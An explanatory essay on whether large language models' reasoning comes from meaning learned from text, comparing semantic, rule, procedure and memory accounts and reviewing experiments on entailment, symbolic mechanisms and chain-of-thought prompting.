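# Where large language models' reasoning comes from: testing whether it rests on meaning learned from text

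## The question and the competing explanations

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. Such models also reason, meaning that they combine facts to reach conclusions that none of the facts states alone. In 2026 this ability extended to research mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in fluid dynamics, and formulated the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the statement and the proof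 as correct.

That leaves little doubt that these systems can reach correct answers to hard problems, but the theorems are weaker evidence of how they do it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months, and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. A correct proof from such a collaboration is equally compatible with a model that applies logical rules and with one that follows learned associations between mathematical ideas while a checker rejects the bad guesses.

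Text carries a structure of meaning (which things go together, and what follows from what). One explanation of models' reasoning is that they learn this structure and use it to reason. There are several competing explanations, and telling them apart requires some background on training.

### Training, chains of thought and forms of inference

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over all the positions in a very large body of text. This objective has no term for truth or validity. To produce an answer, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

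Developers call this long first stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. Many then add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that often includes worked reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes one version as a bridge between pretraining and what follows. In post-training, the last stage, the model usually first imitates detailed step-by-step solutions, and then reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify (Kempt and Lavie, *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, 2026). A reasoning model is one that learned in post-training to write long intermediate steps before it answers.

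Those intermediate steps are the chain of thought. According to Quanta's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the chain of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just the instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model whose training automated the technique. The steps can matter because every token a model writes becomes part of its next input, which gives it working space. Kempt and Lavie cite a formal result from 2024 that transformers (the standard architecture of language models) can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they must answer immediately.

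Reasoning itself comes in several forms, and Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, define them on family relations. Suppose that Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, and that this rule holds:

sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z), for all x, y and z.

Deduction applies the rule to the facts and yields a new fact, that Lisa is Bob's aunt. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Induction goes from cases to the rule. A reasoner without the rule can generalise to it from Lisa, Alice and Bob and many other families in which the mother's sister is the aunt. Abduction starts from an observation and looks for the best explanation. If Lisa is Bob's aunt, perhaps she is Alice's sister and Alice is his mother. That explanation could be wrong even if every fact and rule is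 correct, since Lisa might be the sister of Bob's father.

### Four accounts of the same answer

Suppose a model receives the two facts about Lisa, Alice and Bob and correctly answers that Lisa is Bob's aunt. It might have reached that answer in at least four ways.

On the semantic account, models infer mainly by using relations of meaning learned from text. For example, "sister", "mother" and "aunt" occur together in many sentences about families, and the model would use the relations it learned between them to get from the given facts to the answer. Tang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that learned meanings create strong connections among tokens, and that these connections form what they call a "superficial logical chain".

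The rule account holds that models apply abstract operations that work whatever the words mean. The model would treat Lisa, Alice and Bob as values of x, y and z, and would give the same answer if the relations were called r1, r2 and r3. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report mechanisms of this type in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it sequences of random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and after two examples it completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, the model could not get the answer from associations between particular tokens. Inside the network, they identified components that convert tokens into something like variables, others that predict the next variable, and others that look up the token the variable stands for.

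On the procedure account, models reuse the solution methods shown in training documents. The training text contains many worked kinship puzzles, in which someone lists the relations, links them through the shared person and states the resulting relation. The model would follow the same steps with new names. Kempt and Lavie come close to this position when they describe reasoning as a behaviour that models first learn by imitating successful reasoners and then refine.

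The memory account, the most deflationary, holds that models retrieve or lightly adapt answers and phrasings seen in training, and that the sentence about Lisa is a near copy of others with different names. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta a related hypothesis: models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. His hypothesis partly overlaps with the procedure account, because he thinks the material models retrieve and combine includes the typical steps of solutions.

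When a model acquires its reasoning is a separate question from what the reasoning consists of. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends the view that pretraining supplies the ability and post-training merely formats it, so later training cannot draw out a capability that pretraining did not supply. Kempt and Lavie see a larger change after pretraining. They accept that a model with only pretraining might be a "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues' 2021 label for systems that string together likely words without understanding them, but they deny that the label fits reasoning models. Commercial models are poor evidence for either view. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot see what the pretraining text contained, researchers have seldom examined mid-training, and reinforcement learning acts on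 prior knowledge of unknown extent. All four accounts are compatible with either answer. For example, pretraining might supply the meanings and post-training the habit of working through them in order, or pretraining might supply weak rules that rewards then strengthen.

### How much the semantic account claims

People who say that models reason "by meaning" can intend claims of very different strength.

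The weak version is that meaning helps, in that a model does better when the words in a problem are familiar and fit what it has learned about the world. A content effect is a change in performance caused by what a problem is about while its logical form stays the same. Any content effect supports the weak version, so it is easy to confirm. But it rules out almost nothing, since a model with perfectly general rules might still use them more reliably on familiar material.

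The middle version is that most of a model's reasoning ability depends on meaning learned from text. This is a claim about quantity, so a single success or failure cannot settle it. Testing it requires measuring how much of the ability remains when the meaning is removed, and across how wide a range of tasks.

The strong version is that models have no content-independent rules at all, so one sound counterexample refutes it. If Yang and colleagues are right about Llama3-70B, they have already supplied one, at least for that model. Their result doesn't refute the middle version, because completing ABA patterns is a very small part of reasoning.

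The versions are easy to confuse, and Tang and colleagues' paper moves between them. In the abstract, they hypothesize that meaning does "the most heavy lifting", which is the middle version. They find that meaning plays "a vital role", which requires only a robust form of the weak version. The phrase "rather than Symbolic Reasoners" in the title suggests the strong version. Their experiment replaced the names of relations with bare symbols, and it bears on each version differently.

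### What the accounts predict

In their pure forms the accounts lead to different expectations about four manipulations.

| Account | Symbols replace the meaningful words | The valid conclusion is unbelievable | The problem type is rare in training | Researchers disturb abstract internal structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | Large drop | Errors towards the believable answer | Little effect if the words and their relations are familiar | Little effect on familiar content |
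| Rule | Little or no drop | Little effect | Little effect once the model has the rule | Reasoning fails, whatever the content |
| Procedure | Small drop if the method carries over to symbols | Small effect while the model follows the steps | Large drop if no document shows the method | Failure only where the method depends on that structure |
| Memory | Large drop, unless training text held similar symbol problems | Errors towards what texts usually assert | Large drop | Little effect |

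No single column separates all four accounts. If performance collapses when symbols replace words, that counts against the rule account, but the semantic and memory accounts both predict it, since a problem about r1 and r2 has lost its meaning and no longer resembles most of the training text. Rare problem types separate those two accounts better, because a model that draws on meaning should cope with an unusual type of problem as long as the words are ordinary, whereas a model that retrieves answers should not. The entries for the procedure account are the least certain, because a "method" can be anything from a general habit of writing out the premises to a recipe for one kind of puzzle, and more general methods are harder to tell from rules.

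The accounts can also be true together. In a single answer, a model might use the meanings of words to pick the relevant facts out of a long prompt, follow a routine from its training documents to set them in order, and bind names to variables in the last step. What a model relies on may also vary between tasks, and there is direct evidence that it varies between stages of training.

### Why accuracy alone cannot decide

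The evidence comes from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, in which Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on pattern problems like those of Yang and colleagues. Each problem showed one complete example and the first two tokens of another. After "lamp fig fig, stone river", the correct next token is "river" because the pattern is ABB. After "lamp fig lamp, stone river", it is "stone" because the pattern is ABA.

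In one series of experiments, Li and Webb gave part of the vocabulary a fixed role, so that some tokens only ever appeared as A and others only as B. When every token had a fixed role, a network could identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with its neighbours. The networks scored near the maximum on new problems of the kind they had trained on, whatever the share of fixed-role tokens.

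Li and Webb then intervened on the networks' activity. From many problems they computed the average activity at the third token when it played role A and when it played role B. On a fresh ABA problem they subtracted the A average and added the B average. If the network relied on an abstract representation of the role, its answer should have switched to the one that ABB requires. Although the networks had scored equally, they solved the problem in different ways. The answer switched in 98% of trials with no fixed-role tokens, but in almost none with fixed roles throughout.

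The method could also change as a single network trained. Networks with a vocabulary of only 50 or 100 tokens passed 95% accuracy while the intervention had little effect. When Li and Webb continued training well past that point, the share of switched answers rose sharply. Testing such a network early would therefore have given little support to the rule account, even though later tests would have supported it well.

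Better behavioural tests can recover some of what plain accuracy misses. When Li and Webb reversed the fixed roles at test time, networks with the small vocabulary and fixed roles throughout failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded. Scores on familiar kinds of problem can hide such differences, and this is a greater concern for commercial models, whose training text may have included the benchmark questions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, give this contamination as a reason for using artificial puzzles whose difficulty the experimenter controls. The reasoning models of the time did well on those puzzles up to a certain complexity, then failed completely.

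Failures are ambiguous evidence too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares people and models on everyday causal reasoning, notes that inconsistent performance does not prove that a reasoner is only matching patterns. A person or a model may have an abstract competence but express it only in some cases.

### Kinds of test

In a behavioural test, the experimenter keeps a problem's logical form fixed, varies its content, and observes the model's answers. The new content might include an absurd conclusion or nonce words, which are invented words with no established meaning ("every blick is a dax"). Such tests work on any model, including those whose owners keep the internals secret. Their weakness is that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of answers. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that the behaviour of models working with invented languages moved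 in the direction that the meaning of the rules predicted. It takes this as evidence against purely superficial pattern matching, but takes "no further stance on what the internal representations are like". Its result indicates the minimum that models do and is compatible with most of the four accounts.

Researchers often study a model's internal activity by first training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from that activity. Li and Webb trained probes on one pattern and tested them on the other. The probes transferred according to each token's role in early layers and according to which token was the correct answer in later layers. This suggests that the network first represents roles and then converts them into an output.

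A probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. The activity preserves a great deal about the input, and much of that may have no effect on what the model writes. For example, a probe might be able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones using a model's activity, while the model accepts or rejects each argument by how believable its conclusion is. The information about validity would then be a by-product. Because probes are themselves trained, a powerful one could also learn to compute validity from the premises even if the model doesn't, so researchers prefer simple probes.

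Causal interventions close part of that gap. They deliberately change a model's activity or training data to see whether its behaviour changes, as when Li and Webb exchanged role A for role B. If the answer flips as predicted, the altered activity helped produce it. But an edit can push a network into a state that it never enters on its own, and an edit without effect may mean only that another part of the network carries the same information.

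Other methods use the training data. One of these, tracing, estimates which training documents did most to make a given answer likely. If the memory account is right, those documents should contain the answer or something close to it. If the procedure account is right, they should work through similar problems with different details. If the semantic account is right, the relevant concepts should occur together in them. Tracing requires access to the training text, which few companies give.

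Training from scratch avoids that obstacle, because the researchers write the training data and know what is in it. They can remove one feature of the data, train again and compare. But the networks trained this way are small, and small networks do not always learn the solution that large ones use. Li and Webb's transformers first converted tokens into roles, as Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. The transformers then applied the pattern by rotating their internal representation, whereas Llama3-70B used two further sets of specialised components.

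### Whether to call it reasoning

This research often gets mixed up with a public dispute over the word "reasoning", much of which concerns the chain of thought. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that writing out steps improves models' answers, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that one can remove a lot of it.

Decent evidence supports both of her doubts. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct intermediate steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A third group, at Northeastern University and Berkeley, estimated that 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal causal effect on the answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati,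 Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) conclude that names such as "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces" are harmful because they confuse people about what the models are and lead to questionable research.

These findings are evidence against reading a chain of thought as a report of how the model reasons. A model could apply rules internally and write something unrelated, so the findings don't weaken the rule account or any other.

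Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told Quanta that *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, was wrong because its results came from a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He also said that the model OpenAI used to solve the unit distance problem, an old question in geometry, in May 2026 reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. Quanta notes that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought since 2024, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic publishes theirs, so nobody outside the companies can easily confirm Bubeck's description. Every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings on small open models may not carry over to the newest systems.

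The Riemann proof intensified the dispute but did little to settle it. Aaronson (2026) used the old label ironically in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note because many readers took it literally. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the word "proof", which they reserve for something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. Their objection concerns what mathematicians want from a proof and does not affect the validity of the computer checks of this one.

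Kempt and Lavie define reasoning broadly enough to include a simulated process of reasoning that solves problems, though they consider this form brittle and lacking in common sense. Their definition doesn't settle which of the four accounts is correct. Bubeck thinks it more productive to ask what the models can do than to explain their successes away. Mitchell replies that outside fields like mathematics, where a checker can catch mistakes, people can trust a model only if it gets the right answer for the right reason. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, says a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whatever we call that. The accounts imply different failures. A model that relies on meaning should go wrong where familiar associations point away from the valid answer, and one that relies on retrieval should go wrong where its training text had little relevant material.

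## How predicting words could teach what follows from what

Pretraining adjusts a model only to predict the next token, so the semantic account needs an explanation of how a model learns relations of meaning. The usual starting point is distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning depends on the contexts in which it appears. The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth developed it in the 1950s. In its computational form, a program represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. "Sofa" and "couch" get similar vectors because both appear near words such as "sit", "buy" and "spill".

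Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, distinguish two generations of this technique. Word2vec, from 2013, learned one fixed vector for each word, and vectors of this kind approximately satisfied equations such as king + woman = queen + man. Transformers compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank". Experiments that Arai and Tsugawa cite found that transformer vectors satisfy such equations less well. Transformers' better reasoning is therefore unlikely to come from more accurate arithmetic on the vectors of single words.

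Word similarity isn't enough to determine what follows from what. "Hot" and "cold" occur in nearly the same places, since both describe weather, drinks and bathwater. A program that used only shared contexts would give them similar vectors, even though "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", but not the reverse. Similarity can't capture this direction, because "dog" is exactly as similar to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog". For the semantic account to work, text has to carry information about what follows from what, including the direction.

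### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

That information may come from how people choose their next sentence. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which tells the listener nothing new. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*.

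The theorem assumes Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to convey as much relevant information as they can without saying too much. Such a speaker, who believes that the world is in state w and has already said x, says y next with probability

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α·I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here I is the information y gives a listener who has heard x, and c(y) is the cost of saying y, which is higher for longer sentences. α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. A sentence the listener could already infer has I = 0, and a false one has negative I. The training text is a mixture of texts by many such speakers in different states of the world. The theorem also assumes a language model whose probabilities exactly match the training distribution.

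Let $ mark the end of a text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's result is that x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left side compares the chance that a speaker who has said x goes on to say y with the chance that the speaker stops. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has said y and might repeat it. If x entails y, then in any state where x is true, neither y nor stopping adds information after x. The information terms drop out and only the costs remain, so the left side equals exp(c($) − c(y)). Repeating y also adds no information, so the right side has the same value. The equation therefore holds when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. It contains only probabilities of texts, so it can be checked without observing the world.

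Suppose x is "I have two cats" and y is "I have a cat", and a speaker is 20 times as likely to stop as to add a short sentence that conveys nothing new (the numbers here are invented). Everyone with two cats has a cat, so "I have a cat" adds nothing after either sentence, and both ratios are 1/20. The difference between their logarithms is 0, which indicates entailment. Unlike similarity, this score can change when the order is reversed. After "I have a cat", the sentence "I have two cats" adds information whenever it is true, so averaged over all cat owners, stopping might be only 4 times as likely as saying it. Repeating "I have two cats" still gives 1/20. The difference is now log(1/4) − log(1/20) = log 5, or about 1.6, so there is no entailment.

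"Exactly when" is slightly too strong. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen noted in an erratum that the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x. A speaker avoids such a y in most states where x is true but finds it extremely informative in the rare states where both are true, and the two effects can cancel on average.

A larger problem is that real models fall short of the ideal one. A program that estimated the probabilities by counting sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, it would need about 10¹⁷. A real model would have to generalise from sentences it has seen to sentences it hasn't. The term p(yy) is a particular problem because people so rarely repeat a sentence immediately that a model can predict text very well while getting this probability badly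 wrong.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen got the test to work in a toy language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, using texts generated by simulated Gricean speakers. They used a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it, and its scores were much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for other pairs. Since a trigram model is too simple to be credited with reasoning, the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the probabilities contain information about entailment.

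They also proved a result that doesn't assume Gricean speakers. If every difference in what sentences entail changes the probability of some text, which is hard to deny, then the probabilities determine which sentences entail which. However, the proof doesn't give a method for working out entailment from the probabilities, or guarantee that a computer could carry one out.

### The test on real models

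Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They used four standard datasets of sentence pairs with labels for entailment, and computed the logarithmic score

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

In theory, entailed pairs should score about 0 and other pairs higher. Instead, entailed pairs scored higher, and the score separated the two groups well above chance, though far from perfectly. The models assigned a higher probability to a next sentence when it followed from the previous one, whereas the theory required a lower probability.

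The reversed signal was fairly robust. It was stronger in models that predicted text better, and it grew during the training of Pythia-12b, an open model with public checkpoints, rising sharply on three of the datasets at around a billion tokens. Contradictions, which speakers of any kind avoid, don't fully explain the signal. When Merrill and colleagues removed contradictory pairs, the pattern was much the same, although some of the correlations with model quality weakened.

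Their explanation is that people are much more redundant than Gricean speakers. They used two automatic classifiers to search books, news, reviews and other web text for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them, then checked the results by hand. The share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimate that it would be about 0.001% if speakers always avoided redundancy. About 44% of the cases were repetitions, often for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained about the fruit in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

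Repetition probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Merrill and colleagues still found it in a version of the test designed to cancel repetition's effect. A better candidate is that speakers state conclusions along with the reasons for them. If hearing x first makes y easier to process, a speaker has a reason to say both. The score then becomes E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y), where E is the score that Gricean speakers would produce and Δ(x, y) is how much easier y is to process after x. When reasons make their conclusions much easier to process, entailed pairs can score higher, as they did. This account is preliminary, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

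If the account is right, text carries information about entailment largely because people write down their reasons and then their conclusions. A model trained on such text would be learning from demonstrations of inference, so the theorem would fit the procedure account at least as well as the semantic account.

The reversal also means that similarity could explain the results. A sentence that shares words and a topic with the previous one is more likely to come next whether or not it is entailed, and entailed sentences often resemble their premises. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a baseline for sentence length, which doesn't rule this out. In two of their artificial datasets, however, entailed and non-entailed sentences share about the same number of words with the premise. In one, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and the reversed test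 worked better, which counts against an explanation by shared words alone. In the other, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia", and the original direction worked better. So the models' probabilities do seem to reflect entailment, but through a mixture of tendencies that the theorem doesn't describe. As with a probe, this doesn't establish that the models use that information to answer questions.

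### An early theory of combined skills

Entailment between two sentences is a small part of reasoning. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to explain how models come to combine abilities. They modeled text as a graph linking each piece to the skills a reader needs to understand it, and assumed that these skills combine at random. They also assumed that a model's misunderstandings rise and fall with its avoidable prediction error, which roughly halves when developers scale up a model and its data tenfold. If so, after tenfold scaling a model should be as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and after another tenfold, as good at groups of four. A thousand skills form about a trillion groups of four, too many for training text to cover, so a model that can handle a fair share of them must be combining skills in new ways.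 According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, GPT-4 used six randomly chosen skills in a short text 10% to 15% of the time, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought the work settled whether such models were stochastic parrots. The work was a strong argument against the simplest form of the memory account, but it doesn't help to choose among the other accounts, because a "skill" in this theory could be a rule, a procedure or a piece of word knowledge.

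### Rothschild's argument from the success of language models

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues for the importance of language from the record of AI. His first premise is that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across domains. He uses "domain" to mean a subject area such as location, number or the goals of other agents, and domain-general reasoning combines information from several domains in one inference. In August 2024, for example, he asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the short leg and might fall off, which takes some knowledge of tables, toilet rolls and gravity. Systems without language had done superbly at face recognition and board games, but each was narrow. A game-playing network needed far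 more practice than a person to get good at a new video game.

The next premise is that language is compressed and abstract. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, and *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A video of a bicycle theft records the thief's jacket and the colour of the wall, while the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits and conveys the part the owner cares about. Chess notation is also compact, but it covers only chess, whereas language can describe almost anything.

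Rothschild concludes that language makes general inference computationally tractable. A network that predicts video has an enormous number of possible next frames to choose from, most of which differ in ways that don't matter, and it has to learn which features do. In text, people have already sorted the scene into thieves, locks and bicycles, so a network that predicts words can use its capacity to learn what follows from what.

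The first premise's claim that language models reason is better supported now than in 2024, when Rothschild listed logic, mathematics and long arguments as their weak points. They have since helped to prove major theorems. The premise's other claim, that no other AI system reasons, describes AI in 2024. Rothschild states clearly what would refute it, such as a system with no language training that continues videos in a way that requires reasoning about causes, agents and numbers, or a system that learns new games as quickly as people do.

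In a note from May 2026, he wrote that reasoning models support his conclusions. He added that a new version of the paper would need to discuss them, along with "world models" such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, but that they wouldn't significantly change the basic argument. He doesn't explain how reasoning models support his conclusions, but presumably he means that models improved when they began to work through problems in words. That is some support, but the rewards in their post-training could also explain the improvement. The finding that strings of dots can sometimes replace readable steps is also awkward for his argument, since dots give a model more computation without giving it any language.

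Even if only language-trained systems reason across domains, the compactness of language may not be the reason, because language models differ from video and game-playing systems in several other ways. Text is full of people's reasoning. A video of a theft shows the event, but a police report also contains inferences about when the thief arrived and how the lock broke. A network could learn to reason from those examples, and compactness might matter only because it lets developers fit more of them into training. Text also contains a vast amount of knowledge, and Rothschild concedes that these models benefit from exposure to a lot of information in linguistic form, not from language alone. The arrangement of text may matter too, since one theorem links the value of intermediate steps to which facts appear close together in training.

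The failure of video systems might also be due more to the training method than to the medium. Text comes in discrete units, which suits next-token prediction, and Rothschild notes that it isn't clear what the equivalent method for video would be. He has a better answer to the suggestion that companies neglected the alternatives, which is that video prediction and game playing were both major areas of commercial research.

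To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time. They could train one network on ordinary text and another on equally compact text without arguments or explanations. If the second reasoned as well as the first, that would suggest compactness is the cause. Models first trained on non-linguistic data offer a partial test, because they show whether structure without words can provide some of the benefit.

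Rothschild's argument makes it plausible that compact, abstract descriptions make learning to reason easier, but it doesn't settle what the network learns. A network that doesn't have to process jackets and walls could use the spare capacity to learn relations of meaning, or just as easily abstract rules or general procedures. Of the four accounts, only the memory account directly conflicts with his argument, because he argues that a model couldn't answer so many questions by copying from the available training text.

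### Meaning as a role in inference

The discussion so far has treated meaning and inference as separate, with one supporting the other. Inferentialism, which the philosopher Robert Brandom set out in 1994, holds that the meaning of a word is its role in inference. For an inferentialist, knowing what "aunt" means is knowing what justifies saying that Lisa is Bob's aunt (for example, that she is his mother's sister) and what follows from it (that she and Bob are relatives). The main rival is truth-conditional semantics, which holds that the meaning of a sentence is given by the conditions in the world under which it is true.

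Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism suits language models better than either truth-conditional or distributional semantics. A model trained on text has no independent access to the conditions that make sentences true, but it has a great deal of evidence about which sentences people infer from others. If they are right, a well-known objection by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller is much weaker. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that models cannot learn meaning from text because it contains neither speakers' intentions nor the things that words stand for. An inferentialist can reply that a system learns the meanings by mastering the inferences.

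Others doubt that inference is enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) discusses John Searle's claim from the 1980s that a computer has syntax but no semantics. Havlík rejects such a sharp divide, arguing that even a system that manipulates symbols mechanically must identify a symbol as a symbol, which he counts as minimal semantic content. He also describes Anders Søgaard's view that models can acquire inferential meaning and, under certain conditions, some referential meaning (the connection between words and things), but that pointing at things remains crucial to understanding a language.

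Brandom's theory fits language models less well than the slogan suggests. He treats inferential roles as norms about what speakers are entitled to infer. Text records what people actually infer, including their mistakes, so a model that predicts text well will reproduce a fallacy if it is common enough. Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing norms in post-training, where people rate a model's answers. But ratings also record only what people approve of, and people approve of bad arguments fairly often. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's commitments and the way neural networks process language.

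Even if inferentialism is true, it would bear on whether a model that draws the right inferences understands its words, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism that produces those inferences. All four accounts allow a model to infer "aunt" from "mother's sister". Inferentialism also makes it harder to distinguish the semantic and rule accounts, because if the rule for "aunt" is part of the word's meaning, applying the rule is a way of using that meaning. The two accounts still differ over nonce words, which have no inferential role beyond what the prompt gives them.

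## Small models trained on facts that appear close together

Rothschild's argument left open whether the arrangement of text matters as well as its content. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) approached that question in *Why think step by step?* by asking why writing out intermediate steps, or a chain of thought, often improves a model's answer even though it gives the model no new data about the world. Extra working space may explain part of the benefit, but they looked for a cause in the training data.

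They start from the premise that a document is usually about a few closely connected topics. One text might say that a village takes its water from chalk, and another that water from chalk is hard, while no text mentions both the village and hard water. A model trained on these texts has good evidence for each fact but no direct evidence connecting the village to hard water. Asked directly whether the village has hard water, it can do little better than guess. If it first writes that the water comes from chalk, it has plenty of evidence for predicting that the water is hard. They hypothesize that intermediate steps help when training data is local, meaning that things that strongly influence each other appear together in small, overlapping groups.

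### A world of a hundred variables

To test this, Prystawski and colleagues generated text from Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Each of their networks had 100 variables, named X0 to X99, with values of 0 or 1, and 100 randomly placed arrows. For each of ten networks, they trained a separate transformer on a million samples. The transformers had about 33 million parameters, which is tiny compared with commercial models.

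Each sample listed variables and their values in random order, such as "X17=0, X92=0, X13=0". In the local condition, a program picked a variable at random, took all the variables within a certain number of arrows of it (its neighbourhood), and then dropped each one with 20% probability. In one kind of control, the fully observed condition, each sample contained almost all the variables. In the other, the "wrong" local condition, the program took its neighbourhoods from a different Bayes net, so the variables in a sample often had little to do with each other.

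For each Bayes net, the researchers also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked. Whenever a sample would have included both variables in a pair, the program removed one, so the two never appeared together in the transformer's training data. The researchers then tested how accurately the transformer could estimate the probability of one variable given the value of the other.

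The researchers obtained the estimates in three ways. In direct prediction, the prompt gave the value of the observed variable and the transformer immediately predicted the target. In scaffolded generation, the researchers supplied the names of intermediate variables that together carry all the influence between the observed variable and the target, and the transformer filled in their values before predicting the target. In free generation, the transformer produced both the names and the values of variables until it produced the name of the target. For the last two methods, they averaged the estimates from ten runs.

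### Why chaining should help

Prystawski and colleagues proved a theorem for a simpler world, in which the variables form a single chain and the training text only ever shows neighbours together. They considered the model q that minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).

H(p, q) is the usual pretraining loss, the average of −log q over the training text. H(u, q) is the same average over uniformly random text, and it penalises predictions that are far from uniform. According to the theorem, for any two variables that are not neighbours, the average estimate that goes through the intermediate variables is closer to the truth than the direct estimate.

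The proof compares how the two terms affect each pair of variables. For neighbours, both terms apply, and the best estimate is a mixture of the true conditional probability and an even guess. For variables further apart, the training text contains no evidence, so only the second term applies and the best estimate is an even guess. Chaining the neighbours' mixtures gives another mixture, in which the weight on the truth is the product of the weights at each link. That product shrinks as the chain gets longer but never reaches zero, so the chained estimate always lies between the even guess and the truth.

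Take a chain A–B–C with P(B=1|A=1) = 0.9, P(C=1|B=1) = 0.9 and P(C=1|B=0) = 0.1. C can be 1 by way of either value of B, so the true probability is

P(C=1|A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A model that was never trained on A with C directly estimates 0.5. Suppose it learned each link imperfectly, so that its estimates are a mix of 90% the true probability and 10% an even 0.5. Its 0.9s become 0.86 and its 0.1s become 0.14, and chaining them gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. That is about 0.06 below the true value of 0.82, while the direct estimate is 0.32 below it. Over four such links, the true value is about 0.70 and the chained estimate about 0.63, so chaining is still more accurate than the direct estimate, but by less.

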